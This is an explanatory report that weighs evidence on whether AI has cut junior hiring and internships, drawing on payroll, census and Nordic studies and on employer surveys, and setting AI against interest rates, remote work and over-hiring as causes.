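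Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues of unemployment insurance claims in California, which found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. This is some evidence against the payroll result on layoffs, but it does not directly contradict it because the study was not limited to beginners.

Employment growth also varies with how people use AI in an occupation. Anthropic publishes data on conversations with its Claude models, sorted by whether the user hands over a whole task (automating use) or works through it with the model (complementary use). Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these data to occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation of additional automating use was associated with employment growth about ten percentage points lower. The difference was about four points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close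 to zero for those over 40.

Complementary use of AI had no clear relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly higher employment growth among workers over 40. More recent Claude data gave similar results. The data still cover only one company's models, and people in some occupations may prefer a competitor's.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Among new hires aged 22 to 25, real starting pay shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in more exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a good part of earnings in some of the most exposed occupations, so the study could have missed cuts to them.

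### The gap in other US data

The ADP panel is not a representative sample of the country, so the researchers compared it with the American Community Survey, a large household survey run by the US Census Bureau. The comparison covers 2022 to 2024, the latest year available. Each figure is employment growth among the youngest workers in the most exposed quintile, minus growth among the same age group in the least exposed quintile.

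| Sector | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The overall gap in the survey is so small that it could be zero. But the two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where many graduates hope to start. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. Part of it may exist only because the Census Bureau changed its population weights for 2024 after revising its immigration estimates. Without weights, the overall gap in the survey is about five points, still well short of the payroll figure. The 19% shortfall is therefore best read as a finding about ADP's clients, with good support in white-collar sectors and much weaker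 support elsewhere.

Government employment records also show a decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used records that link workers aged 22 to 24 to their employers. The records identify each worker's industry and state, but not their occupation. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, statistically adjusted early-career employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Employment in less exposed industries held steady.

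Tucker also found that a drop in hiring was the main cause of the fall. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the number of openings may not have, because the rate is the number of hires divided by the number of people employed. If an industry used to employ 100 young people and hire 30 a year, and now employs 80 and hires 24, its hiring rate is still 30%, but it has six fewer openings a year.

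These records classify workers by industry, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed and a programmer at a hospital counts as much less exposed. They will miss some of the changes within firms that the payroll study can detect. Both sources still show a decline that comes mainly from reduced hiring, and their agreement is reassuring because they are so different.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) measured occupations' exposure by what people use Claude for at work, giving full weight to tasks Claude automates and half weight to tasks people do with it. It applied this measure to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Each month, about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 started a new job in an occupation with no measured exposure, and that share held steady. The share starting jobs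 in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point.

After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young people entered AI-exposed occupations was on average 14% lower than in 2022. The result is barely statistically significant, and there was no such drop for workers over 25. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the young people who didn't enter these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. They found no significant rise in unemployment among exposed workers overall.

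### Unemployment among recent graduates

The best-known figures on graduate unemployment come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They cover people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree and are not studying (Poleg, *Graduate unemployment*). The New York Fed reported that their unemployment rate averaged 5.3% in the third quarter of 2025 and rose to about 5.7% in the fourth. It was still 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Poleg notes that recent graduates now have a higher unemployment rate than the workforce as a whole.

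Whether graduates have fared worse than other young people depends partly on the period measured. *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reports that unemployment rose more over two years among recent graduates than among young workers without degrees. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, another think tank, reports that unemployment rose for both groups over three years.

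Fairlie and Wu (2026) provide the most direct test of 2026 in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer enrolled. They focused on June, July and August, when a new class enters the labour market. Unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared each summer only with other summers.

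The rate in summer 2026 was 7.3%, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It had been 6.3% in summer 2022 and 7.8% in summer 2024. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. It did not, since the rate two summers earlier was higher. (The New York Fed's 5.7% is lower partly because it covers a winter quarter and includes people up to 27.)

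The official unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work, so it leaves out graduates who have given up searching. Fairlie and Wu therefore also calculated a broader rate that includes people who say they want a job but are not searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This rate is nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly in summer 2026 either.

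Fairlie and Wu also checked whether unemployment had risen more for recent graduates than for two comparison groups: college graduates aged 30 to 49, and people aged 22 to 25 without a degree. A rise across all groups would probably be due to the wider economy rather than something affecting recent graduates in particular. They found no significant rise for recent graduates relative to either group.

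The second comparison is a weak test of AI's effect. Many young people without degrees work in jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar decline in occupations that do not require a degree. If AI reduced hiring for both groups, comparing them would hide it.

A result that is not statistically significant is also consistent with a modest rise in unemployment. Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that their analysis, which covered workers of all ages, could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. Fairlie and Wu studied a much narrower group over three months of the year, so their analysis could probably detect only a larger change. The one-point increase between summer 2022 and summer 2026 could be real but too small for their method to confirm. Given their results, a sudden surge in graduate unemployment in 2026 is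 still very unlikely.

### How both findings can hold

A graduate who cannot find a job as a programmer may become a teacher or manage a shop. The payroll study then shows one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation, but the graduate is not unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that many first-time job seekers in the survey have no previous occupation on record, so researchers cannot classify them as unemployed programmers even if they trained in programming.

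Such moves have a large effect on the shortfall because each one lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group. Suppose five of the 100 young workers in the earlier example had taken less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. The exposed group would shrink from 57 to 52, and the comparison group would grow from 43 to 48. That alone would produce a shortfall of about 18%, even though all 100 people still had jobs.

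Moves into other jobs probably don't explain the whole decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between quintiles of AI exposure, although that is weak evidence about graduates choosing a first job. Total early-career employment in the panel also fell slightly while employment of older workers grew, so other jobs at these firms did not make up for all of the loss.

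The New York Fed counts graduates as underemployed when they work in jobs that do not require a degree. Underemployment among recent graduates reached 42.5% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then fell to 41.5% in the first quarter of 2026. That is still high, but if many graduates were settling for other work, one might expect the rate to rise. The measure is a rough guide, since a graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a financial analyst has moved to work less exposed to AI without becoming underemployed.

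Others may have gone back to university. Fairlie and Wu leave out anyone enrolled in school, so a graduate who responds to a bad job market by starting a master's degree isn't counted in their sample, even among the sidelined unemployed. If the national decline in exposed jobs is closer to the household survey's figure than to ADP's, there would also be much less unemployment to find.

### Norway and Denmark

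Norway should be a good place to look for early effects, because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, against an EU average of 15%. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026) describes a study by Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono, who analysed records of every employer and employee in the country from 2015 to March 2025. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release.

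Complete national records show a slight decline for young workers in exposed jobs, too small to be statistically significant. These records avoid the main weakness of the ADP panel, so the result is a serious reason to doubt that every country has a gap as large as the American one. But they end 15 months before the ADP data, when the American gap was also smaller than it later became. Iacono said it was "simply too early to tell" whether the trend would continue.

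*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked large Danish surveys on chatbot use to government labour records and found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Danish data show the same age pattern as the American payrolls, with young workers in exposed occupations falling behind. But the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

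## Is AI the cause?

In January 2026, the month in which Hassabis said he could feel hiring slow down, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argued in detail in *Looking for the Ladder* that rising interest rates explain the fall in junior jobs better than AI does. Fabien Curto Millet is Google's chief economist, and Zanna Iscenko leads work on AI and the economy in the same team. Google has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI, but others can check the argument because it uses public dates and commercial data that other researchers also use.

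### Interest rates and timing

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues dates the decline from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet, responding to that study, thought the decline came too soon after the release. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. For AI to be the cause, employers across the country would have had about six months to decide that a new chatbot could replace junior staff, then reorganise the work and cut hiring. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to outside developers in March 2023 and released a version for large companies that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses in a Census Bureau survey planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

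The data company Lightcast collected more than 238 million US job ads from September 2019 to August 2025. When occupations were sorted by the same AI exposure scores as in the payroll study, ads for the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of that year. ChatGPT had not been released when the decline began, but in March 2022 the US Federal Reserve had begun its fastest series of interest rate rises in four decades.

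Higher interest rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this matters most in information, finance, and professional and technical services, which employ about 38% of workers in the quintile most exposed to AI and below 2% of those in the least exposed quintile. Job ads for exposed occupations also fell more than ads for other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

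They also found that, within the most exposed occupations, ads for junior and senior positions had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that the junior ads stabilised sooner. If employers were replacing beginners with AI, one would expect junior ads to fall further than senior ones.

### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Job ads fell in parallel, but in the payroll data employment fell only among the youngest workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet explain this difference with a hypothetical occupation that has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65. Its employers stop hiring for a year and dismiss nobody. The younger groups change as follows.

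| Age group | Workers before | Move up and out | Move in | Workers a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 100 turn 26 | nobody | 300 |
| 26–30 | 500 | 100 turn 31 | 100 turn 26 | 500 |
| 31–34 | 400 | 100 turn 35 | 100 turn 31 | 400 |

The youngest group shrinks by 25% for a reason unrelated to AI: it loses one of its four ages, while the older groups stay the same size.

A much milder cut is enough to match the payroll data. Suppose employers in this occupation kept their hiring of 22-year-olds 12% below its previous level. After 43 months, the time from ChatGPT's release to June 2026, the youngest group would be about 11% smaller, which is roughly how far early-career employment fell in the more exposed occupations. No older group would have shrunk, because the oldest of the new recruits would still be 25.

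This is a good reason not to treat the age pattern as a distinctive sign of AI, but the same argument applies to any cut in hiring, including one that AI caused. Iscenko and Curto Millet still need interest rates to explain why hiring fell further in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also doubt that ageing explains the whole pattern. They found a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that do not require a degree. In those groups, jobs more and less exposed to AI differ less in how much they rely on new entrants, so a general hiring slowdown should affect them more equally.

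### The reply from Stanford

On 9 February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen answered both objections in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. To test the interest rate explanation, they used a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues that estimated how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same study to support their own case. On average, the occupations most exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates. Builders, for example, depend heavily on borrowing, but AI can do little of their work.

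The Stanford researchers then split occupations into two halves by their sensitivity to interest rates. In both halves, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI did worse than average. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for rate sensitivity in their August revision, the 18-point gap in early-career employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles shrank by only a tenth of a point.

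The estimates of rate sensitivity are weak evidence here. They come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not distinguish workers by age. They could easily miss a software company that stops hiring graduates because its investors have become cautious. Better evidence is that the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers kept widening into 2026, even after interest rates stopped rising and then fell. A rate shock can have delayed effects, but it becomes a less likely explanation with each year that hiring fails to recover.

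When Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, the decline became notable only in 2024. They conceded that factors other than AI were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall. The later date does not coincide with ChatGPT's release, but it makes their case more plausible, since by 2024 employers had had time to buy AI tools and learn what they could do. Iscenko and Curto Millet may well be right about 2022 and 2023, even if they are wrong about what came later.

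The later date is not firm, however, since it comes from the less dependable within-firm estimates.

### Over-hiring and education

If Minton Beddoes was right about over-hiring after the pandemic, junior employment in exposed jobs should have fallen back to its normal level and then stopped falling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this at firms with records since 2018. Relative to the least exposed quintile, early-career employment in the most exposed quintile rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It then fell by about 30 points, passing its 2018–2019 level around November 2022 and ending about 17 points below it.

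A return to normal after over-hiring explains less than half of the fall since the peak, and none of the fall since ChatGPT's release. The results barely changed when the researchers left out computer occupations, and changed only slightly when they left out technology firms, where one would expect over-hiring to matter most.

Still, this is an imperfect measure of over-hiring. The 2020 peak partly reflects the lockdowns, when office jobs held up better than in-person jobs. Companies that recruited heavily in 2021 might also need fewer beginners for several years, particularly if those recruits stay. Separations have fallen since 2022, so some recruits may have stayed longer than their employers expected. It would be surprising, but not impossible, if that still held back hiring in 2026.

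Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrank to 9 points, and the remaining gap is only marginally significant. In their panel of firms with records since 2021, the gap shrank from 19 points to 6, a difference that could be due to chance.

If AI is best at the codified knowledge that colleges teach, then education is part of how AI affects jobs, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. Alternatively, something else may have gone wrong for graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they include hardly any graduate jobs with little exposure to AI to use as a comparison. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has a graduate share above 35%.

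One result does support AI as a cause. AI-exposed occupations that do not require a degree show a similar decline, which a problem specific to graduates would not explain.

### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores show where employers could use AI. A more direct approach is to compare employers that use it with employers that don't.

Most studies of this kind use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If junior employment falls by 12% at firms that adopt AI and by 3% at firms that do not, the estimated effect of adoption is the nine-point difference. The 3% represents everything that affected both groups, such as interest rates. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without AI. Researchers cannot observe that, so they check whether junior employment changed at similar rates in both groups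 before adoption.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied the online résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, fewer than 4% of the firms but with about 16% of the jobs.

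From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. In early 2023 it began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. The result was about the same when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which rules out causes that affected a firm's whole workforce equally. They also found that at adopting firms, tasks AI can do became less common in job ads for junior positions but not in ads for senior ones.

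Hosseini and Lichtinger's study is probably the best evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring, because it connects the decline to particular firms and to the tasks AI can do. They also tested fairly directly whether interest rates could explain the decline, by checking whether junior employment at firms that adopted AI was unusually sensitive to surprise changes in monetary policy. They found no sign that it was.

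But firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that advertises for an AI specialist may have just adopted a strategy that calls for fewer, more experienced people, and it might have cut junior hiring anyway. Parallel trends before 2023 make this less likely but don't rule it out. The definition also misses firms whose employees use chatbots without a specialist to set them up. Including these firms in the comparison group probably makes the estimate too small.

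The early timing is a problem for the AI explanation here too. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in early 2023 because they expected AI to take over the work soon, and a new graduate is a poor investment if the job will disappear in two years. They could not test this directly. The timing is more plausible when measured from each firm's first ad for an AI integrator, because junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the ad and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

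If expectations did drive the early cuts, AI would have caused a hiring slowdown before it did any of the work. That fits what Hassabis described, but the slowdown could be temporary. Firms that overestimated AI would eventually run short of staff and start hiring again.

Humlum and Vestergaard used the same method in Denmark but found the opposite, that encouraging chatbot use had not reduced junior employment. Their survey in late 2024 covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces. The estimates rule out an effect of more than a third of a percentage point on young workers' share of employment.

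They calculated how much this could have affected the whole country. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. If young workers' share had fallen by the full third of a point at all of these workplaces, the overall share would have dropped by about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), but it dropped by about 0.6 points, from roughly 8%. Encouraging chatbot use could therefore explain at most about a quarter of the Danish decline, and quite possibly none of it.

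Yet workers in the comparison group also used AI. Even where the employer had no chatbot policy, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work. If both kinds of employer cut junior hiring because they expected AI to improve, the comparison would miss that effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the national decline.

They give several reasons to think the effects on non-adopters were small. One is that 99.5% of workers who did not use chatbots said the technology had not changed their earnings. But everyone surveyed had a job, so the survey could not include a graduate whom an employer had decided not to hire.

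Both studies could be right. Encouraging chatbot use takes a manager little effort, and nearly half of Danish workplaces had done so. Far fewer American firms had created a job for someone to build AI into their work. Perhaps only this more serious kind of adoption reduces junior hiring. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and the within-firm decline in the United States first became notable that year.

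Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make this comparison because their payroll data do not identify firms. Instead, they grouped US states by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. Early-career employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in those with the lightest. This is suggestive, but states with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology companies and more remote work.

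### Sweden and the United Kingdom

Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) used 4.6 million Swedish job ads to test whether the decline in ads followed the rate rise or ChatGPT's release. After the rate rise, ads in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 12% further than ads in other occupations. After ChatGPT's release, they fell by about an additional 6%, which could be due to chance. So far, these results support Iscenko and Curto Millet.

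Then Lodefalk and colleagues looked at who had jobs, using monthly records of every employee in the country. They compared occupations within the same employer, so a downturn across a whole employer could not produce the result. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while for workers over 50 it had risen 1.3%.

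Job ads can therefore follow interest rates while employers change whom they hire. An ad for an analyst looks much the same whether the job goes to a new graduate or to someone with five years' experience. This weakens Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument, which relies on junior and senior ads moving in parallel, because the change may come when employers choose among applicants.

The Swedish study also found a fall of 4.9% among workers aged 26 to 30. In the simple ageing example, nobody hired at 22 after ChatGPT's release would have reached that age group by early 2025, so employers seem to have been hiring fewer people in their late twenties as well.

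These results call for some caution. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs was already changing at different rates before ChatGPT, although for the youngest workers the earlier trend favoured the exposed jobs, so the later fall reversed it. The researchers did not observe which employers used AI. Swedish law also tends to protect longer-serving staff when employers make cuts, so cuts made for any reason could fall more heavily on young workers. Lodefalk and colleagues also acknowledge that Kauhanen and Rouvinen found no comparable effect in Finland, even with the same employer-level design.

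In the United Kingdom, Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, used difference-in-differences to compare firms and occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed (interview in Singh, 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*). According to *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), highly exposed firms in the study reduced employment, mostly in junior positions.

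In a comment below Iscenko and Curto Millet's article, someone who had worked on the UK study wrote that even within the same firm, hiring had been lower where exposure to AI was higher. The commenter argued that interest rates could not be the explanation, since they affect firms rather than individuals. That goes a little too far, because a firm facing higher borrowing costs may cancel a new product while keeping its existing services running, so the people who would have built the product lose out while their colleagues may not. The study also measures exposure to AI rather than use of it, so some other feature of exposed jobs could be responsible, such as how easily people can do them from home.

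### Remote work

Remote work has become the most serious alternative explanation to AI. Beginners learn partly by sitting near people who know more, and managers find it harder to train and supervise someone they rarely see. Experienced employees need less training and supervision, so a firm that expects its staff to work from home has a good reason to prefer them.

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, published by the New York Fed, estimated that remote work can explain 64% of the recent increase in unemployment among young college graduates. They compared jobs that people can do remotely, such as software development, with jobs they must do in person, such as nursing (Fortune, 2026). Exposure to AI did not explain the difference in unemployment between 2022 and 2024, according to Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined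 recent college graduates, research finds* (2026). Harrington told the broadcaster that the story "could really change over the next few years". The 2022 to 2024 period ends just as the within-firm decline in the Stanford research becomes notable, so remote work could explain most of the early damage even if AI has since added to it.

Lambert and Schindler tested AI and remote work against each other as explanations, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They point out that the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by AI exposure and by remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers who look only at AI may therefore blame it for the effects of remote work.

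They measured how much the junior share of new hires fell between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025 for each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. They first considered each kind of exposure alone, then both together to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant.

| Change in junior share of new hires (percentage points) | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, comparing occupations within states | −1.69 | −1.42 |
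| AI, comparing occupations within states | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, comparing groups of jobs within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, comparing groups of jobs within firms | −1.59 | −0.45 |

When AI exposure and remote work are considered together, most of the apparent effect of AI disappears, but most of the effect of remote work remains. Employers' actual behaviour is consistent with this. At firms that had offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022, the junior share of hires later fell by about a percentage point more than at similar firms that had not. The main exception was the United Kingdom, where in one comparison AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring after accounting for remote work, which gives some support to Klein Teeselink's finding.

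Lambert and Schindler also contradict part of Google's case. They use Lightcast ads too, but count an ad as junior if it asks for no more than three years' experience. By that measure, the junior share fell further in occupations more exposed to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet relied on Lightcast's own labels, which it infers from job titles and descriptions. Whether junior ads have fallen in parallel with senior ones therefore seems to depend on how researchers identify a junior job.

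The comparison between AI and remote work is not quite even, because the measure of remote work comes from what employers offered in their ads, while the AI score is a language model's judgement of what AI could do. If the score is a poor guide to where employers use AI, the analysis may attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. Lambert and Schindler simulated this by adding random noise to the AI scores. Even with as much noise as signal, the results favoured the wrong explanation only 4.8% of the time. But the errors may not be random. Employers may have automated much more of the work in one occupation than in another with the same score, and the score doesn't change as AI models improve.

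Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on US payrolls, but found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. In their own analysis, adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduced the gap from 18 points to about 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use job titles and work histories from online profiles, which might explain part of the disagreement.

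Remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should have most affected jobs that can be done from home. In the payroll data, young people in jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, also did worse than those in less exposed jobs. In Sweden, the additional fall in job ads after ChatGPT's release was close to zero in occupations suited to remote work but about 21% in the others.

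Remote work and AI may also be hard to separate as causes because remote work may lead firms to adopt AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Schubert suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Work that a team already does through shared documents and written messages is easier to hand to a language model.

### What would separate the explanations

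Each explanation implies that junior hiring in exposed occupations should recover, or should never have fallen, in different places.

| Explanation | Where junior hiring should hold up or recover |
|---|---|
| Interest rates | At firms that depend on borrowing, as rates fall |
| Over-hiring | At firms that did not expand unusually fast after the pandemic |
| Remote work | At employers that bring staff back to the office |
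| Disrupted education | Among later graduates, whose schooling the pandemic affected less |
| AI | At employers that make little use of it and do not expect to |

The effect of disrupted schooling will take the longest to test, because even the class of 2026 was affected. A typical member of that class was about 16 when the pandemic began. Returns to the office allow a quicker test of remote work's effect, especially when a company brings back some departments before others. If beginners' prospects improve in the departments that return while those departments' use of AI stays the same, remote work was probably holding beginners back.

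Testing whether AI is the cause requires better records of who uses it. Lambert and Schindler call for measures of adoption at individual firms that do not just rise and fall with remote work. Company spending on AI would be a better measure than an exposure score, particularly if researchers could link it to payrolls. Researchers would also need to know what managers expected AI to do when they set their hiring plans, in order to capture hiring freezes that come before adoption.

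An even better test would be an experiment in which a large employer introduced the same AI system in randomly chosen offices a year before the rest, then compared how many beginners each office hired. Interest rates, education and remote work would on average affect both groups equally. But managers in the offices still waiting would have to hire as though the system were not coming, and it is hard to see how the employer could keep the plan from them.

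## What happened to internships in 2026?

In the months before Hassabis spoke at Davos, US employers planned to hire slightly more interns in 2026 than in 2025. Early in 2026, internship ads recovered on Indeed, a general job site, but seem to have kept falling on Handshake, a job site for students. Nobody counted the interns, so Hassabis's prediction is much harder to check for internships than for junior jobs.

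Official statistics barely cover internships. The US household survey records whether people have a job and what work they do, but not whether the job is an internship, and it usually doesn't count unpaid interns as employed. Studies of young workers miss most interns too. The ADP payroll study covers full-time employees aged 22 to 25, while many interns are 20 or 21, and Fairlie and Wu left out anyone still enrolled at university. The remaining evidence comes from surveys of employers, which mostly record intentions, and counts of job ads, which are closer to a measure of actual hiring. But one ad may cover 20 places, and an employer can withdraw it without hiring anyone.

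### What employers planned

Employers expected to hire 3.9% more interns in 2025–26 than the year before, according to NACE's *Employers Plan to Expand Summer Intern Hiring This Year* (2026). NACE, the National Association of Colleges and Employers, represents university careers staff and graduate recruiters in the United States. A year earlier, employers had expected to hire 3.1% fewer interns because large companies planned to trim their programmes. If employers had carried out both plans, they would have had less than 1% more interns in 2026 than in 2024 (0.969 × 1.039 ≈ 1.007).

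Gray's *Employers Expect to Hire Nearly 4% More Interns This Year* reported that 53% of the 284 organisations planned to take more interns and 28% planned to take the same number. NACE collected the answers between 15 October 2025 and 4 January 2026, ending two weeks before Davos, so they can't show whether employers changed their minds later. Only about a quarter of eligible NACE members took part, and those that did are probably keener on interns than most employers. A small agency that used to take one student each summer and now uses a chatbot would probably not be in the sample.

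*College Hiring Outlook 2026*, a survey from Drexel University in Philadelphia (Anandarajan, Gozu and Prisco, 2026), covered more small employers. Two-thirds of the 647 employers surveyed between August and November 2025 had fewer than 500 staff. About 31% planned to take more interns, 48% the same number and 10% fewer, while another 10% planned to take none. This sample probably favours internships too, because the respondents came from Drexel's own contacts and the university has long placed its students with employers as part of their degrees.

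On 29 May, Bloomberg Businessweek cited Drexel's survey in a story about the "nightmare" of finding a summer internship, according to Drexel News' *The Nightmare of Finding a Summer Internship in the Age of AI* (2026). The Next Web's *AI is killing the summer internship*, a retelling of Bloomberg's story, reported that more companies were scaling back their programmes and fewer were expanding them. That may be the trend, but employers planning to take on more interns still outnumbered those planning to take on fewer by three to one.

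The Next Web's account includes a plausible example of AI replacing interns. Katelyn Watterson, who runs a marketing agency and once managed as many as eight interns, found that teaching students the basics took more and more hours, while AI could do a growing share of their tasks, and do them faster.

### Plans for graduate hires

NACE also asked employers twice how many new graduates they would hire from the Class of 2026.

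| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 7 August to 22 September | 12 February to 17 March |
| Employers surveyed | 183 | 185 |
| Projected change in hires (median) | −2.4% | +5.6% |
| Planning more hires | 25% | 34% |
| Planning the same number | 60% | 55% |
| Planning fewer | 15% | 11% |

NACE's *Hiring Flat for the College Class of 2026* (2025) first reported the autumn forecast as a 1.6% rise. That figure was a mean, which a few employers with very large changes can distort. NACE's *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) switched to the median and restated the autumn forecast as a 2.4% fall. Measured by the median, the outlook improved by eight percentage points in about six months.

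But the medians are hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If more than half of employers planned no change, the median should be zero. Perhaps some employers said they were maintaining their hiring but reported slightly different numbers, or perhaps NACE took the median of something other than individual employers' plans. The rise from 25% to 34% in the share planning more hires is easier to interpret, although with samples this small it could just about be chance.

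The growth was mainly at companies with more than 5,000 employees, which planned 8.7% more hires. About half of the respondents were that large. Small firms seem to have been more cautious, since Drexel found that they were about 30% more likely than large firms to have no plans to hire recent graduates.

NACE's *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026) lists the information industry, which includes many software and internet companies, among the five industries increasing their hiring most. But only seven of the 185 respondents were in that industry, and 11 were in the Far West, although the payroll study found that young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs fell most steeply in the West. The survey could easily miss a sharp fall in junior hiring at Californian software companies.

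Few employers said they were replacing entry-level workers with AI. In the autumn survey, 61% said they were not replacing junior roles with AI, 25% were unsure and 14% were discussing it, according to NTD's *Hiring Outlook for College Graduates Worst in 5 Years, US Employers Say*. NACE's *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025* reported that in spring, just over a quarter of employers said AI had reduced the need for the tasks that entry-level workers do, and about 11% were discussing whether some positions might no longer be needed.

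A survey by GMAC, which runs the GMAT entrance test for business schools, suggests that more employers are replacing beginners with AI. One in three said they were replacing entry-level roles this way, according to Fortune's *Gen Z's hiring hell is real* (2026). GMAC surveys recruiters who hire from business schools. Much of the junior work they hire for is analysis and presentations, which AI can help with, so they may well have gone further than NACE's respondents. Employers may also disagree about what counts as replacement. A manager who leaves one junior post empty because the rest of the team now uses AI could honestly answer yes or no.

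### What happened to the ads

Handshake and Indeed count the internship ads on their sites. Handshake has more than 15 million students and 900,000 employers, according to Higher Education Today's *The Changing Landscape of Internships in Higher Education* (2025). The Handshake figures below come from Bloomberg Law's *Internships Are Drying Up, Especially in Tech and Finance* (2024), Handshake (2025) and Washington Monthly (2026). The Indeed figures come from Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), Indeed's research group.

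| Internship ads | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake, all fields | 2022–23 to 2023–24 | down more than 7% |
| Handshake, all fields | January 2023 to January 2025 | down more than 15% |
| Handshake, technology | 2023 to 2025 | down 30% |
| Handshake, professional services | 2023 to 2025 | down 42% |
| Indeed, all fields | start of 2024 to start of 2025 | down 5% |
| Indeed, all fields | early 2024 to early 2026 | level or slightly up |

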